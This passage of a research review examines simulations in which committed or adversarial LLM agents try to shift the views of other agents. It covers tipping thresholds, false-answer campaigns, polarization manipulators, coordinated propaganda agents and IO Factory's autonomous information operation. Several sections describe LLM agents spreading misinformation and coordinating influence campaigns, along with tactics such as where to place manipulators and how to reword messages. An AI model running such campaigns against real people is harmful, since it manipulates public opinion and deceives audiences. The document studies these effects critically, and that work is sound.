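| | Llama 3.3 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 25% |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 26% |
| | Mistral Large | 0.71 | 0.02 | 63% |
| Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, vehicle subsidies | gpt-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 4% |
| | claude-opus-5 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 12% |
| | gpt-5.6-sol | 0.28 | 0.06 | 19% |
| Probine and colleagues, gun control | Llama 3.1 | 0.004 | 0.33 | 0.06% |
| | Qwen3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.9% |
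| | Gemma 3 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 4.5% |

These figures are calculated from fitted weights, since none of the three studies simulated a campaign. The rows for Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues are the least certain. Their paper lists two fitted parameters without writing out the formula, so the calculations assume that one is susceptibility and the other is the weight on an agent's own current opinion. This assumption roughly reproduces the spreads they report. The figure for Mistral Large comes from the model that fitted worst.

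Even so, the differences are large. On gun control, the same campaign has about 70 times as much effect on Gemma 3 agents as on Llama 3.1 agents. On vehicle subsidies, the campaign would need about 26 percent of all accounts to move gpt-4.1 agents as far as 5 percent moves gpt-5.6-sol agents. The "Noah" results are higher partly because no model has a default view of Noah that its agents return to. A simulated campaign about an invented person or product may therefore look more effective than one about a familiar political issue.

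Dhayalkar's simulations did include committed agents, who always assigned a probability of 0.95 to a true answer. Raising their share from zero to 10 percent moved the final average by at most 0.15 but made consensus much rarer. With Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 100 percent of runs to none. Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents fragment a population instead of winning it over. That may be an effect of how consensus is defined, which requires a standard deviation below 0.12. If the calculation includes the committed agents, a population with 10 percent of them fails this test whenever everyone else agrees on a value below 0.55.

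## LLM experiments that vary the number of adversarial agents

Dhayalkar added committed agents to a calculation based on measured responses. Other teams have put different numbers of committed agents into groups of LLM agents. Such experiments can trace a *dose–response curve*, which in medicine shows how a drug's effect grows with the dose. Here the dose is the number of committed agents, and the curve would show whether the tenth agent adds as much as the first or whether little changes until their number reaches a tipping point.

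### Overturning a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had LLM agents play a naming game in which randomly paired agents each picked the letter Q or M without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent's prompt listed its last few encounters but didn't mention a wider group, so agents had no reason to seek agreement beyond their current partner. The groups still settled on a single letter.

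That letter was usually M, although none of the four language models clearly preferred either letter at the start. The preference came from how agents reacted to mixed experiences. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

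To test a campaign, one study started with a group of agents that all agreed on one letter and had some of them always play the other. The campaign succeeded if the agents played the same letter in 95 percent of recent encounters. For most models, this had to happen within 30 rounds.

| Language model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn Q (weak) | Committed agents needed to overturn M (strong) |
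|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The share of adversarial agents needed to tip a group ranged from 2 percent, where one agent converted 47 others, to 67 percent, where it took 16 agents to convert the remaining 8. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any campaign, but a campaign to move them to Q needed 42 percent of the agents. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same threshold in both directions, 21 percent, which is close to the 17 percent that Wyse and Foxall's model gives for a memory of five.

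The figures are coarse, since one agent is 4 percent of a group of 24 and each result comes from ten runs or fewer. They also concern arbitrary conventions rather than beliefs. No agent has grounds for thinking that Q is correct, and each earns points for saying whatever its partner says. Its position is like that of someone who changes messaging apps because their friends did, not someone deciding what to think about immigration. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat the agents as proxies for people.

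### Accounts and encounters

The groups in that experiment had no network, so every agent was equally likely to meet every other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) extended the game to networks of 10,000 agents. They used recorded probabilities of how each of four language models responds to every possible memory, instead of querying a model at every step. The agents chose between the two words in each of 11 pairs, such as "husband" and "wife".

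In the most unequal network, most agents had only a handful of links and a few had up to 100. The median tipping share was 3 percent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they held the least-connected positions.

These three tipping points are nearly the same if we count encounters instead of accounts. Every link is equally likely to be used for the next encounter, so an agent with 50 links plays far more often than one with four. Based on the link counts Passaro and colleagues report, the best-connected 3 percent of agents fill roughly 16 percent of the places in all encounters, and so do the least-connected 35 percent. In all three cases, an ordinary agent at the tipping point meets a committed partner about one time in six.

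This rough calculation uses medians over all models and words, which hide large differences between them. With random placement in the same network, the median threshold was 0.1 percent for overturning Llama 3.1's weak words and 37 percent for overturning the strong words of QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effect of the network also depended on the model. For Phi-4's strong words, the threshold was 29 percent when every agent could meet every other agent, but 13 percent when each had only four links. For Llama 3.1's strong words, the same restriction raised the threshold from 24 to 31 percent.

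### Choosing between opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the words with 100 pairs of opposing positions, most of them political. At each step, one of 50 agents sees which side every other agent supports and chooses a side. It earns nothing for agreeing with anyone. Across nine language models, the chance of choosing the first position followed an S-shaped curve:

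P = ½·(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here *m* is the current balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports the second position to 1 if everyone supports the first. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning. If the curve is steep enough, there is a tipping point, and the formula gives its position. For example, suppose β is 2 and nearly everyone starts on the side the campaign opposes.

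| Chance that an agent picks the campaign's side when the group is evenly split | Campaign share needed |
|---|---|
| 69% | 4% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 31% | 28% |

A moderate leaning in the language model thus changes the required share sevenfold, even though agents conform equally strongly in all three rows.

The simulations showed the same dependence on topic. Using Google's Gemma 3 27B, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones, making 41 percent of the total committed. The group switched from supporting gender self-identification to supporting classification by biological sex, and kept that position after the committed agents left. When 225 committed agents, or 82 percent of the total, argued against renewable energy, the group returned to its original position as soon as they left. In some other cases, a committed share of less than 10 percent was enough for a lasting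 switch.

A switch can last because each agent sees only what the others currently support, so a majority that has switched keeps reinforcing itself. The design probably exaggerates this effect, because the agents have no memory and aren't told their own previous choice, while people usually remember their earlier views. The agents also exchange only labels, so the experiment doesn't test what arguments would add.

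### A false answer in a group of ten

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, tested whether agents committed to a false answer can change other agents' answers to factual questions in a free discussion. Ten agents discussed a single question, such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*, for 16 rounds. None, one or three of them were committed to a false answer, such as Muriel Spark (the correct answer is John Wyndham). The others were not warned. Each agent spoke once per round and saw the previous five rounds.

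After each round, every ordinary agent also answers the question in a separate call that the other agents never see. A language model labels this private answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain. It separately labels whether the agent's public message endorsed the false claim, rejected it, hedged or ignored it. Comparing the two labels makes it possible to distinguish agents that changed their private answer from agents that only went along with the group in public.

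Huang and colleagues ran this with six language models and 143 questions, chosen so that a model would rarely give the false answer unprompted.

| Committed agents | Campaign share | Ordinary agents privately giving the false answer at the end | Range across models and question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 to 3% |
| 1 | 10% | 44.8% | 19 to 74% |
| 3 | 30% | 60.5% | 27 to 81% |

The first committed agent added 44 percentage points and the next two together added 16, so returns diminished sharply. But testing three different numbers of committed agents is too few to show where the returns start to fall. About 80 percent of the final effect was in place by round 4.

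Much of this change didn't show in the public discussion, so an observer who read only the posts would have underestimated the campaign. With three committed agents, ordinary agents held the false answer privately after 51.6 percent of the turns in which they could have seen the claim, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. This is the reverse of the conformity that synthetic consensus might produce, where people repeat a view they don't hold.

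The private answers might only have summarized the discussion, so Huang and colleagues went back to a sample of the transcripts and asked the agents what they themselves believed. The share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 percent. But this is "belief" in a narrow sense, because the discussion changes the agent's prompt and not the language model. Before any discussion, the same models gave the false answer 0.2 percent of the time. The experiment can't show whether a person would still hold the false answer a week later.

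### Why honest agents helped so little

Huang and colleagues tested whether a larger group weakens the influence of a single committed agent, as it should if agents correct one another. They paired one committed agent with one ordinary agent, so the committed agent wrote half of all messages instead of a tenth. But the ordinary agent ended with the false answer in 45.6 percent of cases, compared with 39.3 percent for ordinary agents in the group of ten on the same questions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

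The small average difference combines large effects in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer 83 percent of the time when alone with the committed agent and 46 percent of the time when honest agents were also in the group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave it 47 percent of the time when alone with the committed agent and 71 percent of the time in the group.

One reason is that many agents with the right answer didn't defend it. With three committed agents present, agents with the right answer rejected the false claim in only 62 percent of their turns. Converted agents also seem to have spread the false claim. An agent's chance of switching in a given round was 9 percent if no other ordinary agent had switched and 66 percent if at least five had. This comparison probably overstates the spread, because when agents are easily persuaded on a question, many will have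 switched and the rest will be likely to switch even without their peers' influence.

Knowing more facts didn't protect the agents either. On one set of questions, GPT-OSS-120B and Tencent's HY3 each knew 85 percent of the answers beforehand. With three committed agents, GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer on 80 percent of the facts it had known, and HY3 on 25 percent.

The pairs also show that campaign share is a poor predictor of the effect here. Raising the share from 10 to 50 percent by removing honest agents made little difference, while raising it from 10 to 30 percent by adding committed agents made a clear difference. Several agents may be more persuasive than one that speaks often, or the converted agents in the larger group may have persuaded others. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the number of accounts while keeping the number of exposures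 fixed.

### Six accounts and the spread of opinion

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, studied much smaller shares of adversarial agents in larger networks and measured polarization. At each step, one agent writes a post on a topic such as remote work. The agents it can influence read the post, and a language model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, updates each reader's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1. Each agent has its own level of activity and stubbornness.

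The researchers turned two, four or six existing users into manipulators and moved each to the extreme it already leaned toward. Because some manipulators promoted one side and some the other, the study measures variance rather than a shift in the mean.

*Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) describes the data behind the two real networks as containing 548 Twitter users and 556 Reddit users. If the team used the full networks, two, four and six manipulators are about 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 percent of users. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021) lists slightly smaller versions, with 531 and 546 users, which barely changes these percentages. The team also used synthetic networks but doesn't give their sizes, so the percentage of manipulators in them can't be calculated.

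Polarization rose faster and ended higher with each increase in the number of manipulators. The most effective way to place manipulators was to spread them across large communities with moderate average opinions, alternate between the two sides, and favor well-connected users. This worked better than choosing users at random, or simply choosing those with the most links or those who connected different parts of the network.

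Polarization also depended heavily on whether the manipulators could themselves be influenced. Those whose opinions stayed at the extremes raised it much more than those who started there but often drifted back. Only the first group are committed agents in the sense used here.

The manipulators' share of users again understates their share of posts. Persistent manipulators had the maximum activity level of 1, while most ordinary users posted much less. If ordinary users averaged 0.1, for example, six manipulators among 548 users would write about 10 percent of all posts. The polarization measure also includes the manipulators. If everyone else's opinions had a variance of 0.05, placing six users at the extremes would raise the overall variance by about a fifth even if they persuaded nobody.

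### Defences that fell short

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues then tested two kinds of defence. In the first, selected users acted as moderators, who posted at the maximum rate and either stayed neutral or opposed the prevailing side around them. The contrarian moderators generally worked better than the neutral ones in highly polarized networks under attack. Without an attack, they could increase polarization by exposing users with moderate views to extreme opinions.

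The second kind changed the platform for everyone. The team added neutral posts or randomly chosen older posts to what agents read, created links between strangers, or made readers ignore half of the posts from users with strong opinions. It also raised everyone's activity, which had a notable effect because the manipulators then wrote a smaller fraction of all posts.

The defences reduced polarization compared with an undefended attack but generally didn't return it to the level of the matched baseline. That is a demanding standard, and these were simple versions of each defence. None of them removed the manipulators, which a platform would try first. The results were in the same direction with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, although the size and speed of the increase in polarization varied.

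### Why there is no common percentage

A few committed agents had visible effects in very different settings. One agent in a group of 48 overturned a convention, one in ten misled almost half of the others, and about 1 percent of users increased polarization. These shares can't be used to rank the campaigns by efficiency because the outcomes differ. The 1 percent of users raised variance, while the one agent in 48, about 2 percent, converted the whole group.

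The effect of adding agents also differs. In Huang and colleagues' discussions, the first committed agent did most of the damage, whereas in the naming game one more agent can turn failure into complete success. From these results, an operator would draw opposite conclusions about whether to add accounts.

Even if studies measured the same outcome, the language model's leanings would complicate comparisons between them. In the naming game, reversing the campaign's direction moved the threshold for Llama 3.1 from zero to 42 percent. Testing only one direction doesn't show whether a campaign is powerful or the agents were already inclined toward the position it promotes.

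These percentages also can't simply be scaled up to a platform, because five agents out of 24 may not have the same effect as five million out of 24 million. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that a group's preference for one convention changes with its size, in ways that differ between models. Passaro and colleagues describe two word pairs on which small, fully mixed groups of Llama 3.1 agents agree, while large ones stay divided indefinitely.

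## Simulated campaigns on whole platforms and what coordination adds

A campaign with ten accounts may do better than one with a single account simply because more people see it. Huang and colleagues could not rule out a similar explanation in their small groups, because each committed agent they added also added messages. On a platform, extra accounts can help in three ways.

Suppose an account with 100 followers posts in favor of a new road. If nine more accounts join in, each with 100 different followers, 1,000 people see a post instead of 100, a gain in *reach*. The ten accounts can also use *teamwork* by reposting one another, dividing up the arguments or timing their posts. A resident who sees all ten may conclude that ten people have separately decided the town needs a road. Synthetic consensus relies on this *apparent independence*. In the statistical model of *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*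 (2026), someone who treats every report as independent makes predictions that get rapidly worse as reports from a single source multiply.

Coordination often works by increasing reach. In a student competition on a simulated platform, one team had 40 bots, and whenever one posted, the other 39 liked the post within minutes. This was enough to push a post to the top of the trending page, according to UNSW's *Training the next generation to spot AI misinformation* (2025). The post gained readers, but it may not have persuaded them any better than the same post from a single popular account. To measure what coordination adds besides reach, an experiment has to give coordinated and uncoordinated campaigns the same number of exposures.

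### More accounts, more readers

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) simulated a platform with 900 ordinary agents and, in the standard setup, 100 campaign agents that spread misinformation. One experiment varied the number of campaign agents from 1 to 100 while keeping the number of starting posts the same. Likes, reposts and comments from ordinary agents rose with the number of campaign agents and then leveled off. Engagement was higher with many campaign agents that each acted rarely than with one that acted often.

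Reach alone could produce this pattern. In the simulated network, any two users have a 10 percent chance of being linked, so one campaign account is linked to about 10 percent of ordinary users. Ten accounts are linked to about 65 percent, 30 accounts to 96 percent and 100 accounts to practically everyone, so adding accounts beyond a few dozen reaches hardly anyone new. These figures only approximate reach, because the recommendation system also shows posts to users who aren't linked to the author. Still, Ren and colleagues did not keep the number of exposures fixed, so reach remains a possible explanation. They also measured engagement, not belief, so ordinary agents' opinions may not have changed.

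### Knowing one's teammates

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of teamwork. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary agents on a platform modeled on X. The researchers based the ordinary agents on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed. All 50 agents ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

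The campaign agents worked under one of three conditions. In the simplest, each agent knew the goal but not who else was pursuing it. In the second, each also knew its teammates' names. In the most organized, the agents also reviewed their results every five steps and proposed ideas, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. Each condition had three runs of 50 steps.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
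|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Ties among campaign agents, out of all possible | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary agents' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary agents' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
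| Diversity of the audience (0 to 1) | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as explicit planning. This is true of the ties within the team. But ten agents have only 90 possible ties, and they had already formed about three-quarters of them in the simplest condition, so planning could add few more. For the hashtag, the overlap in re-shares and the re-shares by ordinary agents, knowing the teammates produced only about 40 to 60 percent as much gain as planning did.

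The agents may also have been told to coordinate, not just given their teammates' names. The body of the paper says they had no explicit guidelines for coordination, but the appendix says the prompt that named their teammates included explicit instructions to coordinate. Some of the teamwork that appeared spontaneous may therefore have been the agents following instructions.

Teamwork brought the campaign more re-shares, but engagement was about as concentrated among ordinary agents as it was without teamwork. The diversity score, which measures how evenly a campaign agent's interactions are spread among the ordinary agents who engaged with it, showed only small differences between conditions, and these were not statistically significant. Opposed agents adopted the hashtag fastest when the campaign planned jointly, but they generally needed many more exposures than sympathetic agents, over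 80 percent of whom had adopted it after ten exposures.

Orlando and colleagues counted an agent as an adopter if it posted or re-shared anything containing the hashtag, and they acknowledge that this need not imply support. An opponent who used the hashtag to mock the candidate would also count. They didn't measure opinions before and after the campaign, so the study can't show whether the average opinion shifted.

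Three runs per condition are also very few. In the goal-only runs, the hashtag's share of original posts had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, larger than the 12-point difference between that condition and joint planning. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the University of Southern California's account of the research, reports that the team later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and found consistent results.

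### Leaders and timing

More central control doesn't always help. Ren and colleagues compared a campaign whose leader assigned tasks with one whose members watched and imitated one another. The leaderless campaign drew more engagement, which they attribute to its more varied behavior. But in Orlando and colleagues' study, the group with a shared plan did best. The results don't necessarily conflict, because that plan came from suggestions by all ten agents, whereas Ren and colleagues' leader assigned the tasks.

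A coordinated campaign can also choose when its messages arrive. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, tested the effect of timing while keeping the number of messages delivered constant. Two opposing campaigns had equal budgets for reaching a network of 30 LLM agents, and each could use its budget early, late or evenly over time, which gave nine combinations of schedules.

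No schedule was best against every opposing schedule, and no pair of schedules formed a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by switching. There was such an equilibrium when a bounded-confidence population received messages at the same times and places. This difference is weak evidence that timing matters in a more complicated way for LLM agents, because chance variation between runs could also produce it. If one side's gain is the other's loss, a table of nine random numbers would have no equilibrium 70 percent of the time.

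Nasim and Fay also compared the campaigns with matched baselines on eight claims, some false, some disputed and some well supported. For some claims, a sizeable part of the apparent campaign effect was drift that also occurred without a campaign. After they subtracted this drift, the direction of the remaining change depended more on how well the evidence supported the claim than on which side the campaign was assigned. One likely reason is that campaign agents sometimes failed to argue their assigned side, especially when it contradicted established evidence.

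### One source against four

In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) asked whether several accounts persuade better than one when the audience sees the same number of campaign posts. They *preregistered* their main analysis, meaning they fixed it before looking at the results so that they couldn't choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

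In each trial, 12 ordinary agents discussed a platform policy, such as labels on AI-written content, for six rounds. They began evenly divided between support and opposition. From the second round on, every agent saw four posts from other ordinary agents and one from the campaign. In one version, a single campaign account wrote a post each round and every agent saw it. In the other, four accounts each wrote a different version of the same argument, and the program rotated these among the agents. Both campaigns therefore had 60 exposures, one for each of the 12 agents in each of five rounds.

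The full experiment had 448 trials, with seven language models, four topics, four random starting points and four conditions. Half of the trials tested the two campaigns, and the rest examined the effect of the feed without a campaign. Agents reported their positions on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Language models | Extra shift with four sources | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four core models | +0.057 | −0.009 to 0.125 |
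| Three larger models | −0.040 | −0.113 to 0.035 |

Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect also failed the preregistered consistency test, which required it to be positive in at least two-thirds of topics. It was positive in only two of the four topics among the core models, and in only one among the larger models. For the largest Qwen model, four sources did significantly worse than one.

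This null result is fairly informative. The upper end of the core models' interval is about 2 percent of the six-point scale, so a large average advantage for four sources is unlikely in this setting. But apparent independence had little chance to affect the agents, because each saw only one campaign post at a time and could notice several accounts agreeing only by comparing posts from different rounds. Someone who opens a feed may see four strangers making the same complaint at once.

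The experiment also varied the four accounts' names and wording together, so a benefit from one could have hidden a disadvantage from the other. Usman and Williamson therefore describe their result as a test of the whole four-source package. They don't claim that coordination is harmless, since real campaigns can gain reach, choose their targets and exploit people's social identities.

The clearest effect in the experiment came from showing agents one another's most-liked posts, with no campaign involved. Their own posts became slightly more similar in wording than when they saw only the topic. This similarity makes coordination harder to recognize, though it doesn't mean the agents' opinions converged. The problem was severe in *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram channels. Its ordinary channels were so alike that they resembled a coordinated campaign, and detection software could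 not pick out the actual campaign.

### When two judges disagree

Usman and Williamson's audit of their measurements is as useful as their main result. In an earlier exploratory study, they tried to measure whether agents repeated misinformation. A keyword search found no cases, although some posts closely restated the false claim. A measure of similarity in meaning found such posts but could not distinguish agents who endorsed the claim from those who rebutted it.

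Usman and Williamson then used two language models as judges to label each agent's final position. The two judges' labels matched in only 43.6 percent of cases, compared with about 24 percent expected by chance given how often each judge used each label. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.258, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The two sets of labels even differed on the direction in which the tested interventions worked, so Usman and Williamson declined to rank the interventions.

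This problem doesn't affect the comparison of one source with four, because the agents chose a position on a fixed scale. But many platform simulations use a language model to score free text, and if they use only one model, researchers can't tell whether another would have given a different answer.

### Seeing the sources together

An experiment outside social media gives a reason to repeat the matched-exposure test with several campaign posts visible at once. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave language models news reports containing false claims about invented people, about whom the models had no other information. In one comparison, each model received three identical reports, either all from one outlet or each from a different one. The table shows how often the models accepted 80 such claims.

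| Language model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 0% | 71% |
| phi4 | 21% | 62% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% |

The last two columns use the same number of reports with the same text, so neither exposure nor wording can explain the difference between them. For Llama 3.2 and phi4, the outlet names made the same report far more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost everything after a single report, and the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant.

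More sources didn't always make a claim more persuasive. When Llama 3.2 was given ten copies from ten outlets, it accepted 44 percent of the claims, down from 71 percent with three. Telling the models that all the copies came from one wire story affected them very differently. With three copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted none of the claims, while Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted about as many as before.

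The difference from Usman and Williamson's result may come from how the sources were presented to the models. Four accounts that appear in successive rounds are harder to count than three outlets shown side by side. The subject matter also differed. An assigned position on political advertising can make an agent resist persuasion, while a model asked about a stranger's life has only the reports to go on. Model size is a less likely explanation, since Llama 3.2 and phi4 are about as large as the models Usman and Williamson used.

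Evidence on whether repetition sways language models is mixed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discount exact repetitions, which suggests that they can detect some kinds of dependence between messages. Pasting the same text from many accounts might therefore add little to a campaign's influence on these models, though rewording the text could get around the discount.

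Ordinary agents can also unintentionally make a campaign's claims look independently confirmed, by agreeing with one another after they have all read the same misleading posts. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumor more than half of the time even when they decided by majority vote. The rate also stayed at half or more with a judge that could see the original material.

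### A complete campaign

IO Factory, the system built by Olejnik and colleagues, simulates a campaign from its planning to its final evaluation. Agents called operators run the campaign's accounts. A manager reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators guidance, but never posts. The main runs had 10,000 ordinary agents, called civilians, and 1,000 operators, so operators made up about 9 percent of the agents.

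One campaign tried to increase both support for eating insects and trust in Russia. Another tried to lower trust in public institutions. The team ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with a matched baseline. Opinions were on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Campaign's aim | Mean shift toward the aim | Exposures assessed per civilian | Exposures that changed an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.13 | about 50 | 29% |
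| More trust in Russia | 0.13 | about 50 | 34% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.34 | about 60 | 90% |

All three shifts were statistically significant, so the simulator produces them reliably, but they were small, at 1.3 percent of the scale for the first two and 3.4 percent for the third. Polarization also rose, by about 5 percent in the first campaign and 22 percent in the second.

In the campaign on trust in institutions, far more of the posts that civilians saw counted as relevant, so each civilian had more than three times as many opinion-changing exposures as in the other campaign. The larger shift in trust therefore doesn't necessarily mean that this opinion was easier to change.

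How often civilians posted about a topic was also a poor guide to how much their opinions on it changed. At the end of the first campaign, about 2.9 percent of their assessed posts concerned trust in Russia and 1.0 percent concerned eating insects, yet the two opinions had moved by the same amount.

### What the weights decide

After a language model has rated a post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and its own confidence in that reading, IO Factory's fixed rule calculates the change in the civilian's opinion:

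change = persuasiveness × trust in the account × civilian's own weight × repetition weight × topic's update rate × direction × judge's confidence

The program adds this change to the civilian's opinion and cuts off the result at 0 or 10.

Suppose a civilian whose trust in public institutions is 6 sees an operator's post attacking the courts. The model rates the post's persuasiveness at 0.6 and its own confidence at 0.9. The civilian's trust in the account is 0.5 and their own weight is 0.8. They haven't seen the post before, so the repetition weight is 1. The topic's update rate is 0.1, and the direction is −1 because the post lowers trust. These values are invented, but they show how the formula works:

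0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 × (−1) × 0.9 = −0.0216

The civilian's trust falls from 6 to about 5.98. Around 16 such exposures would produce the shift of 0.34 that Olejnik and colleagues found.

Doubling the update rate to 0.2 would have doubled the size of every step and roughly doubled the final shift, except where opinions reached the end of the scale or changed what civilians posted next. Halving the rate would have roughly halved the shift. The same posts, seen by the same civilians, could therefore have produced a shift of about 0.17 or 0.67 instead of 0.34. Neither evidence about people nor the campaign's share of accounts determines which figure is right.

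The repetition weight is the part of the formula most relevant to coordination. It shrinks each time a civilian sees the same post again, until it reaches a minimum. If it halves each time and the minimum is 0.1, seeing one post ten times lowers the civilian's trust by about 0.05, while seeing ten equally persuasive posts once each lowers it by 0.22. Under this formula, a campaign that rewrites its message has about four times the effect of one that repeats the same post.

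But that advantage would be the same if one trusted account wrote all ten versions, because no factor in the formula counts how many accounts agree. Apparent independence can affect opinions in IO Factory only if it influences the model's rating of a post, even though some of the researchers who built IO Factory had warned in *Science* about synthetic consensus.

The experiment can't measure what coordination adds either, because its baseline removed the operators as well as the manager. The measured shift is the effect of having a campaign rather than none. To isolate the effect of coordination, Olejnik and colleagues would have to run 1,000 operators who share the goal but receive no common guidance, and show civilians their posts as often as in the original campaign.

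The judge is a further source of uncertainty. In the reported runs, Gemma 4 31B both wrote the operators' posts and rated how persuasive they were. Using the same judge with and without the campaign keeps the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right. Usman and Williamson's two judges agreed so little that another model might produce quite different shifts from the same posts. Olejnik and colleagues call for comparing the judge's ratings with those of people.

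Olejnik, the lead researcher, has since described the work more boldly, writing in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". The runs support this claim only for campaigns inside a simulator, where the program checks each proposed action and supplies measurements of public opinion that real operators would not have. The post also says that larger runs, with up to 100,000 civilians, gave results consistent with the main ones, but the paper uses its 100,000-civilian run only to show that the system works at that scale.

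### An election with seven million bot posts

People designed the campaigns in Capture the Narrative, the student competition mentioned above. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes how 108 teams from 18 Australian universities spent four weeks trying to influence an election in a fictional country. Each team could run up to 40 bots, and the organizers assigned teams alternately to the two candidates. The voters were 4,000 LLM agents that read posts and news and could change their opinions after each interaction according to a probabilistic rule.

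The bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60 percent of everything on the platform and nearly 1,800 for each voter. Some teams had planned subtle persuasion but switched to spam when they noticed that the scoring rewarded volume. The paper reports surveys of the students but not how the campaigns affected the voters.

UNSW's article reports that the left-leaning candidate won the simulated election. When the organizers reran the simulation without the teams' content, the vote shifted by 1.7 percent and the opponent won. The article presents this as a measurable effect of the bots.

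One additional run isn't enough to show that, because chance affects how voters respond and two identical elections could end differently. If 4,000 voters each chose by coin toss, the results of two elections would differ by at least 1.7 percentage points about one time in eight. Simulated voters have political leanings, which should make the result more stable than that, but a chance event early in the campaign could influence many of them at once. The organizers would need to repeat the election several times with the bots and several times without them.

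Even if reliable, the 1.7 percent difference would be the net effect of opposing campaigns. About half the teams supported each candidate, so most of their influence may have canceled out. The result could have come from two powerful campaigns of nearly equal strength or from two weak ones.

### Coordination without extra reach

The simulations provide good evidence that coordinated LLM agents can spread their posts more widely, but much less evidence that coordination makes each exposure more persuasive. The only experiment here that compared one account with several at equal exposure in a social feed found no reliable advantage to using several, but its agents never saw two campaign accounts at once. The news experiment suggests that this omission could matter a lot, at least for some models.

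A small extension of Usman and Williamson's design could settle the question for LLM agents. Every agent would see three campaign posts per round, and the researchers would separately vary whether the posts came from one account or three and whether their wording was identical. If three accounts were more persuasive than one even when the wording was identical, the cause would be that the accounts seemed independent. If only the wording mattered, a single account with enough different arguments would be just as persuasive as three.

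Researchers running the same experiment should also ask agents for their opinions in private, to separate persuasion from conformity. An effect on LLM agents would not show that people respond the same way to several accounts that agree.

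## Experiments with human participants

Experiments with people suggest that several accounts that agree can, at least briefly, move opinions further than one account making the same arguments. Most of this evidence comes from studies of about a hundred volunteers who spent less than an hour with the accounts. The best-known experiment on committed minorities involved no arguments.

### A tipping point in a paid naming task

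In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group played in random pairs. Both partners saw a picture of a face, which stayed the same throughout the game, and typed a name for it. Each won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they differed. Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

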